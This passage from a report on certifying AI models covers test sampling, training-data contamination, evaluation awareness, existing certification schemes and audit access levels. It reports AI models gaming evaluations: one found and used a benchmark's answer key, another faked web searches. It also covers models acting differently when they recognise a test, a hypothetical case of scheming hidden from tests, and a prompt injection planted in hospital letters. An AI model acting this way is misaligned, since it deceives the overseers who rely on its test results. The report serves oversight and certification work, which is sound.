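3. a test on independent random samples from that domain

The definition must explain how to draw a random case, and it must be clear enough that independent experts understand it the same way. For software that reads X-rays, it would specify the machine, the patient's position and the patient population. Testers need this definition to draw a random sample, and a minimum requirement to judge whether the result is good enough.

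Doms works for the certifier TÜV AUSTRIA, which could profit from compulsory testing, but the statistical argument is sound regardless. TÜV AUSTRIA now uses the three conditions in its audits. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) lists inadequate domain definitions among the common problems the company's auditors have found.

Other certifiers leave more to the applicant. *AI Assessment in Practice* (Forster, Schilling and colleagues) describes a scheme in which the applicant defines and justifies its own performance measures and states the performance it expects. A model could pass by meeting a low target, so a buyer would need to read the targets as well as the certificate.

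Nessler and colleagues also reject any restriction on the design of a training set as "at best futile", since a representative dataset doesn't guarantee a fair model. They are right about fairness, but the experiments with filtered biology text showed that leaving a subject out of the training data can keep a model from learning it.

General-purpose models are hard to certify this way because they have no single domain. People use the same chatbot to write poems, check contracts and ask about chest pain. Nessler and colleagues think a certifier could test how a chatbot answers "typical first prompts", but not what a determined user could get out of it. Someone who wants a forbidden answer will keep rephrasing the question, and those attempts are not a random sample. Even if each attempt independently had only a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would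 be 63%.

For ordinary use, a developer can define the domain from its own records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They randomly sampled users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same checks on its real conversations.

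The predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75. They were much better than OpenAI's usual tests at showing whether a problem would become more or less common. But for GPT-5.4 they did no better overall than assuming each problem would stay as common as with the previous model. The simulation was most useful for problems whose frequency changed considerably.

A certificate based on such a test would cover a clearly defined but narrow range of uses. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not allowed the company to use their data. The sample also described past use, and people may ask a more capable model for different things.

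Outside testers rarely have access to users' conversations with a developer's model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted failure rates were usually within a factor of about three of the real rates, but the errors were about 37 times as large for failures connected with tools and longer tasks as for other failures. A certifier could use public conversations for a rough check of a chatbot, but would need the developer's records for an agent that edits files or sends emails.

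### Is safety a property of the model?

Some researchers doubt that anyone could certify a model as safe, however good the sample. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published by AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends mostly on how and where people use a model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email lures someone to a harmful website. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. Only the website is malicious, and the model has no information about it, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

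Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they concede exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. The same goes for reproducing memorised copyrighted text.

O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protections work best in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so a blanket rule doesn't help. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't think work on models is useless.

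Certifiers could avoid much of the dispute by following construction law, where a certificate for a steel bar covers the bar's strength but not the safety of the building. They could state how often a model refuses a defined set of requests and leave the buyer to decide whether that is enough for a school or a bank. But when harmful and harmless requests look the same, as in the phishing example, no refusal rate can measure whether the model tells them apart.

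The certificate would also have to list the protections included in the test. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has additional classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. A refusal rate measured on Fable would not apply to Mythos, even though their weights would have the same hash.

### When the test is in the training data

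The rule of three assumes that the model has not seen the test questions before. Nessler and colleagues insist that no information about the questions may reach the training process, through either the data or the engineers. They therefore reject fixed test sets for certification and want new questions drawn after training. Although they oppose rules about the composition of training data, their position gives certifiers a reason to examine it.

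Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request that its training data paired with a proper refusal, but only 90% of those it has never seen. If 80% of the test questions were in the data with such refusals, the model will score 98%. With a list of the matching questions, the certifier can score the remaining 20% separately and find that the model refuses about 90% of unseen requests. Making the list only requires searching the training data, so the data is directly useful for certifying behaviour even without a theory of how training shapes it.

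A certifier should search the training data for a test's name and for descriptions of its format, because searching for the exact questions may not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models trained on invented documents about the design of safety tests then scored safer on such tests. Their written reasoning gave no sign that they knew they were being tested. The search has to cover post-training data too, including synthetic examples.

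A model with internet access can also find the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a question came from BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. This can happen even when the training data contains no test answers, so to catch it a certifier needs a log of what the model did during each trial.

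New questions written after the developer has committed to the final weights avoid most of these problems, but they are expensive and may not stay secret. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it receives all the certifier's questions and could train the next version on them.

### When the model recognises the test

Language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, so they could behave differently when tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it which ones came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were among the signs of a test.

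A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider it while working. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned such a test in 1.2% of cases in one group and 26.8% in the other, compared with 0.018% in real use. Some recognition does not appear in written reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a standard coding test, and in under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic also describes test recognition in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized".

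It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* summarises conflicting results. Recognition raised refusal rates in one open model, Kimi K2.5, but had little effect in experiments on other open models. The kind of test the model thinks it is taking may explain part of the difference. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied how Qwen3-32B, an open model, responded to potentially harmful requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when its reasoning described a test of its boundaries. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look more dangerous as well as safer.

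Researchers have also tried to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested by altering its internal activity. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, TheZvi quotes Anthropic's report that this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the same change may weaken refusals directly. Anthropic adds that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would help in real use too.

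The possible error is too large for a certifier to ignore. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the limit is 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often when it sees no sign of a test, the true rate is 25%. More trials of the same kind would only measure the 5% more precisely. The certifier would have to present the same tasks in both a realistic form and an obviously artificial one, and compare the results.

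Tests based on real conversations help with this. When Williams and colleagues used such tests, measures of recognition stayed within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But ordinary conversations contain few requests for help with a biological weapon, so certifiers still need artificial tests for the most serious risks. A failure in an artificial test is still informative, because it shows that the model can give the dangerous answer.

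Developers sometimes stop trusting a test. Anthropic says it chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). That is a good reason to distrust the results, but a certifier should still see them and decide how much weight to give them.

### When the testers don't try hard enough

A test for a dangerous ability can also miss it because the testers were unskilled or gave up early. Suppose a team gets weapons advice out of 90% of the models that can give it, and raises a false alarm about 10% of those that can't. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to one-ninth of their earlier value. If the team succeeds with only 20% of the dangerous models and has the same false-alarm rate, finding nothing lowers the odds by only 11%.

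Kaur recommends measuring the testers' skill with a positive control, a model known to have the ability. If the testers can't draw the ability out of that model, their failure to find it in a new one proves little. A notified body similarly checks the calibration of a steel mill's machines before relying on them. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed with them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much to trust the published clean results.

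Kaur also warns against counting each message as a trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has made one attempt. To get a second independent attempt, someone else would have to start again without knowing what the first expert tried.

### When the tested version isn't the one in use

The largest error in OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

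They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real product. When they had GPT-5.4 answer messages it had already answered for users, some rates still differed. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the real set-up. They suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which they have since changed.

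A certifier who compared hashes would have found nothing wrong here, because the weights were the same. The certifier would also have needed the instructions, tools, filters and software settings. If the developer sells access to a model online, the certifier could instead test it through ordinary customer accounts. Those tests would cover the model with all of these in place, and the developer would find it harder to treat the certifier differently from other customers.

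People other than the developer also change the weights of open models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of versions with their safeguards deliberately removed are available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They include hundreds based on gpt-oss, a model whose release OpenAI had delayed for more safety testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the developer can't recall the files after release. A certificate for the original model would not cover the altered versions.

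### What developers would have to disclose

A certifier would need the following information to judge a test result. The list overlaps with a reporting template that Kaur proposes.

| Disclosure | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every test run, including failed, stopped and discarded ones | The developer submits only its best result, as Arconic did with its fire tests |
| Hash of the weights, with the instructions, tools, filters and software settings | The tested version differs from the one in use |
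| How the testers chose the questions, and what use they represent | The failure rate doesn't apply to real users |
| Number of independent trials, answers per question and failures | Nobody can calculate an upper limit |
| When testing was due to stop | The developer stops at a lucky moment |
| Scoring method and its error rate | The scorer overlooks failures |
| Testers' success rate with a model known to have the ability | Weak testers make a dangerous model look harmless |
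| Signs that the model recognised the test, and results from realistic versions | The model behaves differently in use |
| Logs of the model's actions during the test | The model looks up the answers |
| Search of all training data for the questions and for descriptions of the test | The model has learned the test |

The scoring method matters because the scorer is often another language model, which can miss failures. If it catches only 80% of them, 3,000 trials with no detected failures put the upper limit on the true failure rate at 0.125%, not 0.1%. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the models used to evaluate Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so they may share its blind spots. People could score a random sample of the answers to estimate how many failures the scoring model missed.

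Developers already have most of this information. The EU asks for some of it in its Model Report, but only for the most capable models. In nine public reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate given with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Publishing these two numbers would take almost no effort and would let any reader apply the rule of three.

Searching the training data requires more cooperation from the developer. The developer should first commit to the final weights, so that it can't train them on the test questions afterwards. The certifier can then run the search on the developer's premises and take away only the list of matches, which keeps the rest of the data secret. The certifier also needs a training record that links the searched data to the tested weights.

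## Which AI certificates exist already, and what disclosures do they rest on?

Some AI companies already hold certificates about where they got their training data or how they manage their work with AI. Regulators also approve products that contain AI, such as software that reads brain scans, but each product has a defined job. The table gives the claim behind each of five schemes and the evidence for it.

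| Scheme | Claim | What the applicant provides | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly Trained | The developer had permission to use all its training data | Written answers about its data and internal processes | A non-profit organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has a working system for managing AI | Policies, risk assessments and records | A private certifier |
| Aviation learning assurance | A trained component works under stated conditions | Data requirements, training records and test results | The aviation authority |
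| FDA change plans | The maker can safely make certain future updates | List of updates, test methods and pass marks, analysis of risks | The US Food and Drug Administration |
| AI Act rules for high-risk systems | The system meets the Act's requirements for its intended purpose | Technical documentation and, for some systems, the datasets | Often only the maker; sometimes a notified body |

### Permission to use the training data

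Ed Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained after leaving the image-generator company Stability AI because it trained on copyrighted work without permission. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* accepts four sources of data: material that a rightsholder supplied for training under a contract, material under a suitable open licence, material in the public domain worldwide, and material that the developer owns. The public-domain category is strict because copyright terms differ between countries. A novel published in the United States in 1929 is now free to use there, but if its author died in 1970, it remains under copyright in the EU until the end of 2040.

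The same rules apply to any outside model in the product and to any model that generated synthetic training data, so a developer can't avoid them by relying on another company's model that was trained on pirated novels.

Applicants to Fairly Trained answer a list of questions in writing. They must have a thorough process for checking their suppliers' rights, and another for recording which data went into each training run. Fairly Trained can ask for more information and reviews each certificate every year. But as Newton-Rex described the process in early 2024, in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, it didn't include inspecting developers' systems. He called much of the process "trust-based" and thought that was adequate for now, because companies that train without licences are usually open about doing so.

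That is a fair argument for a scheme that separates companies that buy licences from those that claim they don't need any. It doesn't help with a developer that licenses most of its data and doesn't disclose the rest. The fees also pay for little inspection. A company with revenue above $10 million pays $6,500 in its first year. If an auditor costs $1,500 a day, that buys about four days' work, which isn't enough to trace the sources of a large dataset.

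Fairly Trained started with nine certified companies in January 2024. None of them made text generators, and Newton-Rex said at the time that he knew of no large language model that could qualify. In March 2024 the organisation certified one, KL3M from 273 Ventures, according to Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*. By December 2025 the Fairly Trained list had 13 entries, all but KL3M in music or sound. Bria, one of the first nine, was no longer on it. The list gives no reasons for removals, so a buyer can't tell whether a missing company changed its data or just didn't renew.

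The certificate also doesn't show who gave permission. A record label or picture library can give it on behalf of its artists, so a certified model may have been trained on a photographer's pictures without anyone asking her. The certificate doesn't cover payment or credit either. Fairly Trained expects rightsholders to negotiate those themselves once they can refuse permission.

Some products are only partly certified. An image generator can combine three models, one of which interprets the user's words, and each may have different training data. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains that a company can certify one of these models if it tells users which parts of the product the certificate doesn't cover. A similar rule would have helped buyers of Reynobond cladding, because its certificate didn't distinguish between the riveted and cassette versions.

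### How an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main international standard for managing AI. According to CEPA, a think tank, it requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Some of the controls in its annex deal with the quality and origin of data. Each organisation decides which controls apply to it and must justify any it leaves out.

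Suppose a developer's policy is to record where every dataset came from. An auditor can pick ten datasets and ask for their records. If all ten records exist, the auditor can conclude that the policy works without opening the datasets or testing the model. The auditor may still have no way of knowing about an eleventh dataset that nobody recorded.

A certifier first examines the organisation's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. KPMG (2026) describes a three-year cycle, with smaller surveillance audits in the second and third years and a full audit in the fourth.

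ISO/IEC (2025) set out rules for the auditors in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006. Its final draft bars certifiers from advising their clients on AI management, recommending particular solutions or carrying out their internal audits, even under another name. The Board of Agrément and LABC lacked this independence when they negotiated the wording of Kingspan's certificates with the company. The draft also requires the audit team to understand the client's kind of AI and its use, such as image recognition in healthcare, although no single auditor needs all of this knowledge.

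The draft bases the length of an audit on the number of people who work on the organisation's AI, with adjustments for other factors. A company that trains a large model and a company that only uses one could therefore start from the same number of audit days. They could also receive the same kind of certificate, because the standard covers organisations that develop, provide or use AI.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, received a certificate in November 2024 for four named services, including Bedrock, and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Customers use Bedrock to run models from Amazon and other developers. The certificate covers how AWS manages the services, so customers can't learn from it what data Anthropic or Meta used to train a model they run there, or how often the model gives dangerous answers.

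The number of certificates is uncertain. NovelVista, a training company, cites rough industry estimates of about 350 certified organisations in mid-2026. ISO's annual survey first included the standard in its 2025 edition, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). That survey found 1.6 million certificates for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard.

A management certificate can still help with certifying a product, because ISO/IEC allow the product certifier to use it as part of the evidence instead of repeating the same checks. Construction rules work similarly when a notified body inspects a steel mill's production control and also tests the bars. An AI buyer with only the management certificate has the equivalent of the mill inspection without the bar tests.

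### A camera that finds the runway

Aviation authorities usually certify software by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it. If an alarm must sound below 500 feet, an engineer can point to the line that compares the altitude with 500. Engineers can't do this for a neural network, because they didn't write its weights. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, therefore developed "learning assurance", which applies similar discipline to the data and the training.

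In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation. The specifications cover AI that assists people or works alongside them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to fit this general framework into the rules for each field of aviation. The 2025 proposal created no certificates. The standards organisations SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for developing aviation AI, ARP6983 or ED-324. It takes an approach similar to EASA's and focuses at first on models that finish learning before they enter service.

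Suppose a company wants to certify a camera system that finds the runway during landing. It must first define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the system has to work. These might include distance to the runway, height, angle of approach, light, weather and type of surface. If the company divides each of the six conditions into five ranges, it gets 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, combinations. It can then strike out the impossible ones, such as bright sun in thick fog.

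The company then has to show that its data have three properties:

- **Complete** data cover the whole domain. With 20 pictures of each combination, the company would need about 312,500 pictures. If it has none of wet runways at dusk, it must collect some or exclude those landings from the domain.
- **Representative** data resemble real use. If one landing in 1,000 takes place in snow at dusk, a representative set of 20,000 pictures contains about 20 of them. That may be too few to learn from, so the company might add more for training and correct for this when it calculates overall performance.
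- **Independent** test data share nothing important with the training data. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 1,800 nearly identical pictures in a minute. If the company sorted them at random into training and test sets, the system could pass by remembering a landing it had already seen. The company should keep whole flights apart, and preferably whole airports.

Learning assurance still requires testing, unlike the rule that exempts mineral wool from a fire test. The company tests the trained network on the separate data, then again on the aircraft's own computer, because converting a network to run on different hardware can change its answers. The assessor examines the data partly to check whether the test results apply to the whole domain.

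Under EASA's guidance, the system should also monitor its own inputs. If the fog becomes thicker than the domain allows, the system has to warn the pilot, who can land without it. A certificate for 15,625 combinations of conditions would be much less useful if the system kept giving confident answers outside them.

### Approving updates in advance

Makers of medical software want to keep retraining it, which creates a problem that mostly doesn't arise with the runway camera. In the United States, a maker normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned updates without asking permission each time.

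The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. The maker first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the new version and release it, including the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The maker of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals, and promise to release a new version only if it finds at least 90% of bleeds, with 95% confidence. If a retrained version finds 930 of 1,000 bleeds in the test scans, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91.4% to 94.6%, so the maker can release it. If it finds 910, the interval starts at about 89.2%, and the maker has to keep the old version.

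The maker must also keep the test scans away from the people who train the software. If they see the results of every attempt and keep adjusting the software, it may improve on those 1,000 scans without improving on other patients' scans. The FDA doesn't repeat the test for each update, so it relies on the maker to follow the plan and keep records that an inspector can check later.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, but only some of these devices have a change plan. A plan doesn't let the maker turn the software into a different product. The maker could add scans from another brand of scanner if the plan included this, but would need a new review before selling the software to find tumours.

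A language model developer could write a similar plan for monthly updates, with fixed tests and pass marks. The FDA can approve such plans because everyone agrees on what the software should find. A plan for a chatbot would protect only against the failures its tests measure, and retraining can cause damage in unrelated areas.

### The EU's route for high-risk systems

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it has certain sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, or if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside assessment. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also suit the places and people the system is intended for.

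A program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs in Spain would probably fail if its maker had trained it only on the careers of American software engineers. The maker has to document where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what it assumed about them, and how it looked for biases and gaps. This is much closer to aviation's approach than to the documentation forms for general-purpose models. Those models have no intended purpose against which to judge completeness.

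For most of the sensitive uses, including hiring, the maker assesses its own system. It prepares the technical documentation, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, in a process similar to the one a maker of sinks follows under system 4. An employer can't tell from the mark whether anyone outside the company has looked at the data.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception. Their makers can assess their own systems only if they fully apply officially recognised standards, and otherwise need a notified body. Those standards aren't ready, so outside assessment is currently more likely. Makers of lifts, medical devices and other products with their own EU safety laws follow the procedures in those laws, which often involve a notified body.

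A notified body that assesses a biometric system under the AI Act can examine far more than the AI Office receives through a documentation form. It gets full access to the training and test datasets where its task requires it, if necessary over a secure connection. If the maker's tests don't satisfy it, it can run its own. If all other reasonable checks prove insufficient, it can also request access to the trained model and its parameters. EU law can therefore already require an AI developer to open its data to an independent assessor, though only for a small group of systems.

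CEN and CENELEC are still developing the European standards that would turn Article 10 and the other requirements into detailed instructions. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. The two bodies released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment in October 2025, and another planned standard covers dataset quality. ISO/IEC 42001 can't simply replace these standards. The certifier DQS notes in *ISO 42001 explained* that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't by itself make a company compliant with the Act.

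The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, largely because the standards are late. The rules will now apply to systems with sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. No maker has yet had to obtain a certificate under these rules, so nobody knows how strictly notified bodies will interpret phrases such as "sufficiently representative".

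The rules will be hardest to apply when a company builds a high-risk system on someone else's general-purpose model. If the Spanish hiring program used such a model, the program's maker could document the job applications it used for fine-tuning and testing, but it would know little about the trillions of tokens used to train the original model. The Model Documentation Form would give it only a rough account of their origin and processing. That wouldn't be enough to show that the original data were representative of Spanish warehouse workers, and they almost certainly weren't. The maker would have to rely on tests of the finished program or persuade the model's developer to disclose more.

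### Could a narrower use make a general-purpose model certifiable?

The runway camera and the brain-scan software are in some ways easier to certify than a chatbot. An engineer can list the conditions in which they will work. Experts can agree on the right answer, such as whether a picture contains a runway. The camera's only output is an estimate of the runway's position, so even its worst mistake is of a familiar kind.

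Unlike the camera, a chatbot has no single domain to divide up. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible messages of 100 words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but experts would disagree on the best answer to many of the rest.

Much of this changes if the certificate covers only one use. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to copy drug names and doses from doctors' letters into a form. The certifier can define the domain as letters from five departments, in four layouts and three ranges of length, either typed or scanned. That makes 120 combinations, so testing 25 letters of each would take 3,000 letters. A pharmacist can determine the right answer for every letter. If the letters are newer than the model, they can't have been in its training data, so the test is independent even though the developer has never disclosed that data.

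The hospital's model can still do many other things. A letter could contain an instruction, planted by a patient or copied from a website, to ignore the form and do something else. A format check wouldn't catch it, because the letter would have an ordinary layout and length. The runway camera has a milder version of this problem, because someone could paint a false runway on a field but couldn't instruct the camera to do a different task.

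The hospital can limit the damage with ordinary software around the model. If the form accepts only drugs from a fixed list and doses within a safe range for each drug, the worst result is a plausible but wrong entry. That is still dangerous, but the pharmacist can measure how often it happens and check the riskiest drugs by hand. If the tool also wrote free-text advice to patients, these limits would no longer work, and the certifier would face many of the difficulties of certifying a chatbot.

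A restriction in the terms of use would be much weaker than one enforced by the software. A developer could write "for copying prescriptions only" in its documentation and still sell a model that answers anything. After the Grenfell fire, Arconic argued that builders had misused its panels, but nothing about the panels prevented such misuse. A certificate can rely on a restriction only if the software rejects inputs and blocks outputs outside the permitted use, and the certifier has tested that it does.

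The certificate would then cover the hospital's tool, not the model. A bank that used the same model to answer customers' questions would need its own domain and tests. The developer could save both some work by having facts about the weights certified once, such as whether it had permission to use the training data, because those facts don't depend on how anyone uses the model.

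## Who should see the disclosures, and when should a certificate lapse?

An AI developer can let a certifier inspect its training data without publishing it, as a steel mill opens its records to a notified body. Buyers then have to trust a judgement whose evidence they can't see, so it matters who chose the certifier, who pays it and how much the developer let it examine. Certificates for AI models can also go out of date within weeks, because developers keep changing their products.

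### Confidential or public?

Developers give several reasons for showing their data only in confidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore prefers to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish their conclusions.

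The worry about malicious actors applies to data as well as to weights. If a developer published the list of dangerous documents it had filtered out, so that anyone could check the filter, the list would also show malicious actors which documents to look for. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed more than 8% of the documents, too many for a list of them to be much of a guide, but a more precise filter would produce a list more useful to those actors. A complete list of crawled websites would also show an attacker where to plant 250 harmful documents.

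Confidentiality offers less protection against lawsuits. A US court can order a third party to hand over relevant documents, so a novelist who sues a developer could try to obtain the certifier's file. The certifier can reduce this risk by inspecting the data on the developer's premises and taking away only hashes and results.

Rightsholders have good reason to want more than a certificate. If a certifier reports that a developer had licences for 99% of its books, a novelist still doesn't know whether hers is among the other 1%. Even if the figure is 100%, the certifier has decided for her what counts as a licence. With a search tool that the certifier has checked, she could find out whether her book was in the data, but not whether the licence was sound.

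Researchers want openness because outsiders catch mistakes that insiders and hired experts miss, such as the mismatched versions of OLMo 2 1B. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) goes further, arguing that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra also thinks that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements.

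This is a strong objection to confidential certificates for behaviour that experts don't yet know how to test, but a weaker one to certificates for data claims. A competent certifier can use existing methods to check in private whether a certain book is in a dataset and whether the developer had a licence for it.

### What the public version left out

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a public version and a fuller private one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and published two reviews.

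In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

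A reader of the public version could therefore have reached the same verdict for the wrong reason. The reason matters because a risk that is low only while models are weak will rise as they improve, whereas good monitoring might keep it low.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments but did not change its conclusions. Anthropic seems to have published no direct reply. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that it was starting to give a METR team "employee-like access". However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked under the earlier terms and saw only the report.

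For the second review, Anthropic also gave METR extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but a reader could just as easily have imagined a factor of 1.3.

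This time Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Every certifier should have this right. The developer keeps its secrets, and readers learn when they are missing something important. METR made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May, METR (2026) also published the original and updated versions of another review, with an appendix on the differences. Nobody outside the Board of Agrément could compare drafts of the Reynobond certificate when Arconic's Claude Wehrle was correcting them.

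### Four levels of assurance

The access a certifier needs depends on how much it has to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of the leading developers. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What it could conclude | What it could still miss |
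|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through a programming interface, with safety filters on or off; the company's statements about training | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
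| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs and data; records of computing use; interviews with staff | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; detailed logs; any system or decision | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
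| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs on all machines; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR's October review would not meet even AAL-1, because the reviewers didn't test any models.

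An AAL-1 auditor has only the developer's word for how the model was trained. At AAL-2 the auditor sees samples of the data, which are poor evidence that the developer used no unlicensed books. Certifying that claim requires at least AAL-3, with access to all the data and a training record that ties them to the weights. A claim about how often a model refuses certain requests is much easier to check. An auditor could certify it with little more than AAL-1 access if the developer also disclosed the details of its tests.

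The levels apply to whole companies because an accurate audit of one product can still misjudge the company's overall risk. A developer may have a well-protected chatbot and a more capable internal model without the same filters. An auditor certifying only the chatbot can ignore the internal model, provided the certificate names the chatbot rather than the company.

### Keeping secrets from each other

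The certifier also has secrets, mainly its test questions. Both sides can protect their secrets with a secure enclave, the protected area of a chip described earlier. The developer loads the encrypted model, the certifier loads the encrypted questions, and the chip runs a program that both have approved. The program releases only the agreed result, such as the number of failures.

OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, though only with small models that weren't in commercial use. The method suits a fixed test better than an investigation, because a tester who wants to follow up a strange answer may need a new program and the developer's approval for each new question about the data or the model's internals.

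Older methods leave more room for judgement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, or that only part of the audit team sees the most sensitive material. Companies that plan to merge already use such "clean teams" to examine each other's secrets. The certifier can also divide the work so that nobody learns the complete recipe. These measures protect the developer's data, but they don't hide the certifier's questions from the developer. To hide the questions, Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can't watch.

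### Who pays, and who checks the certifier?

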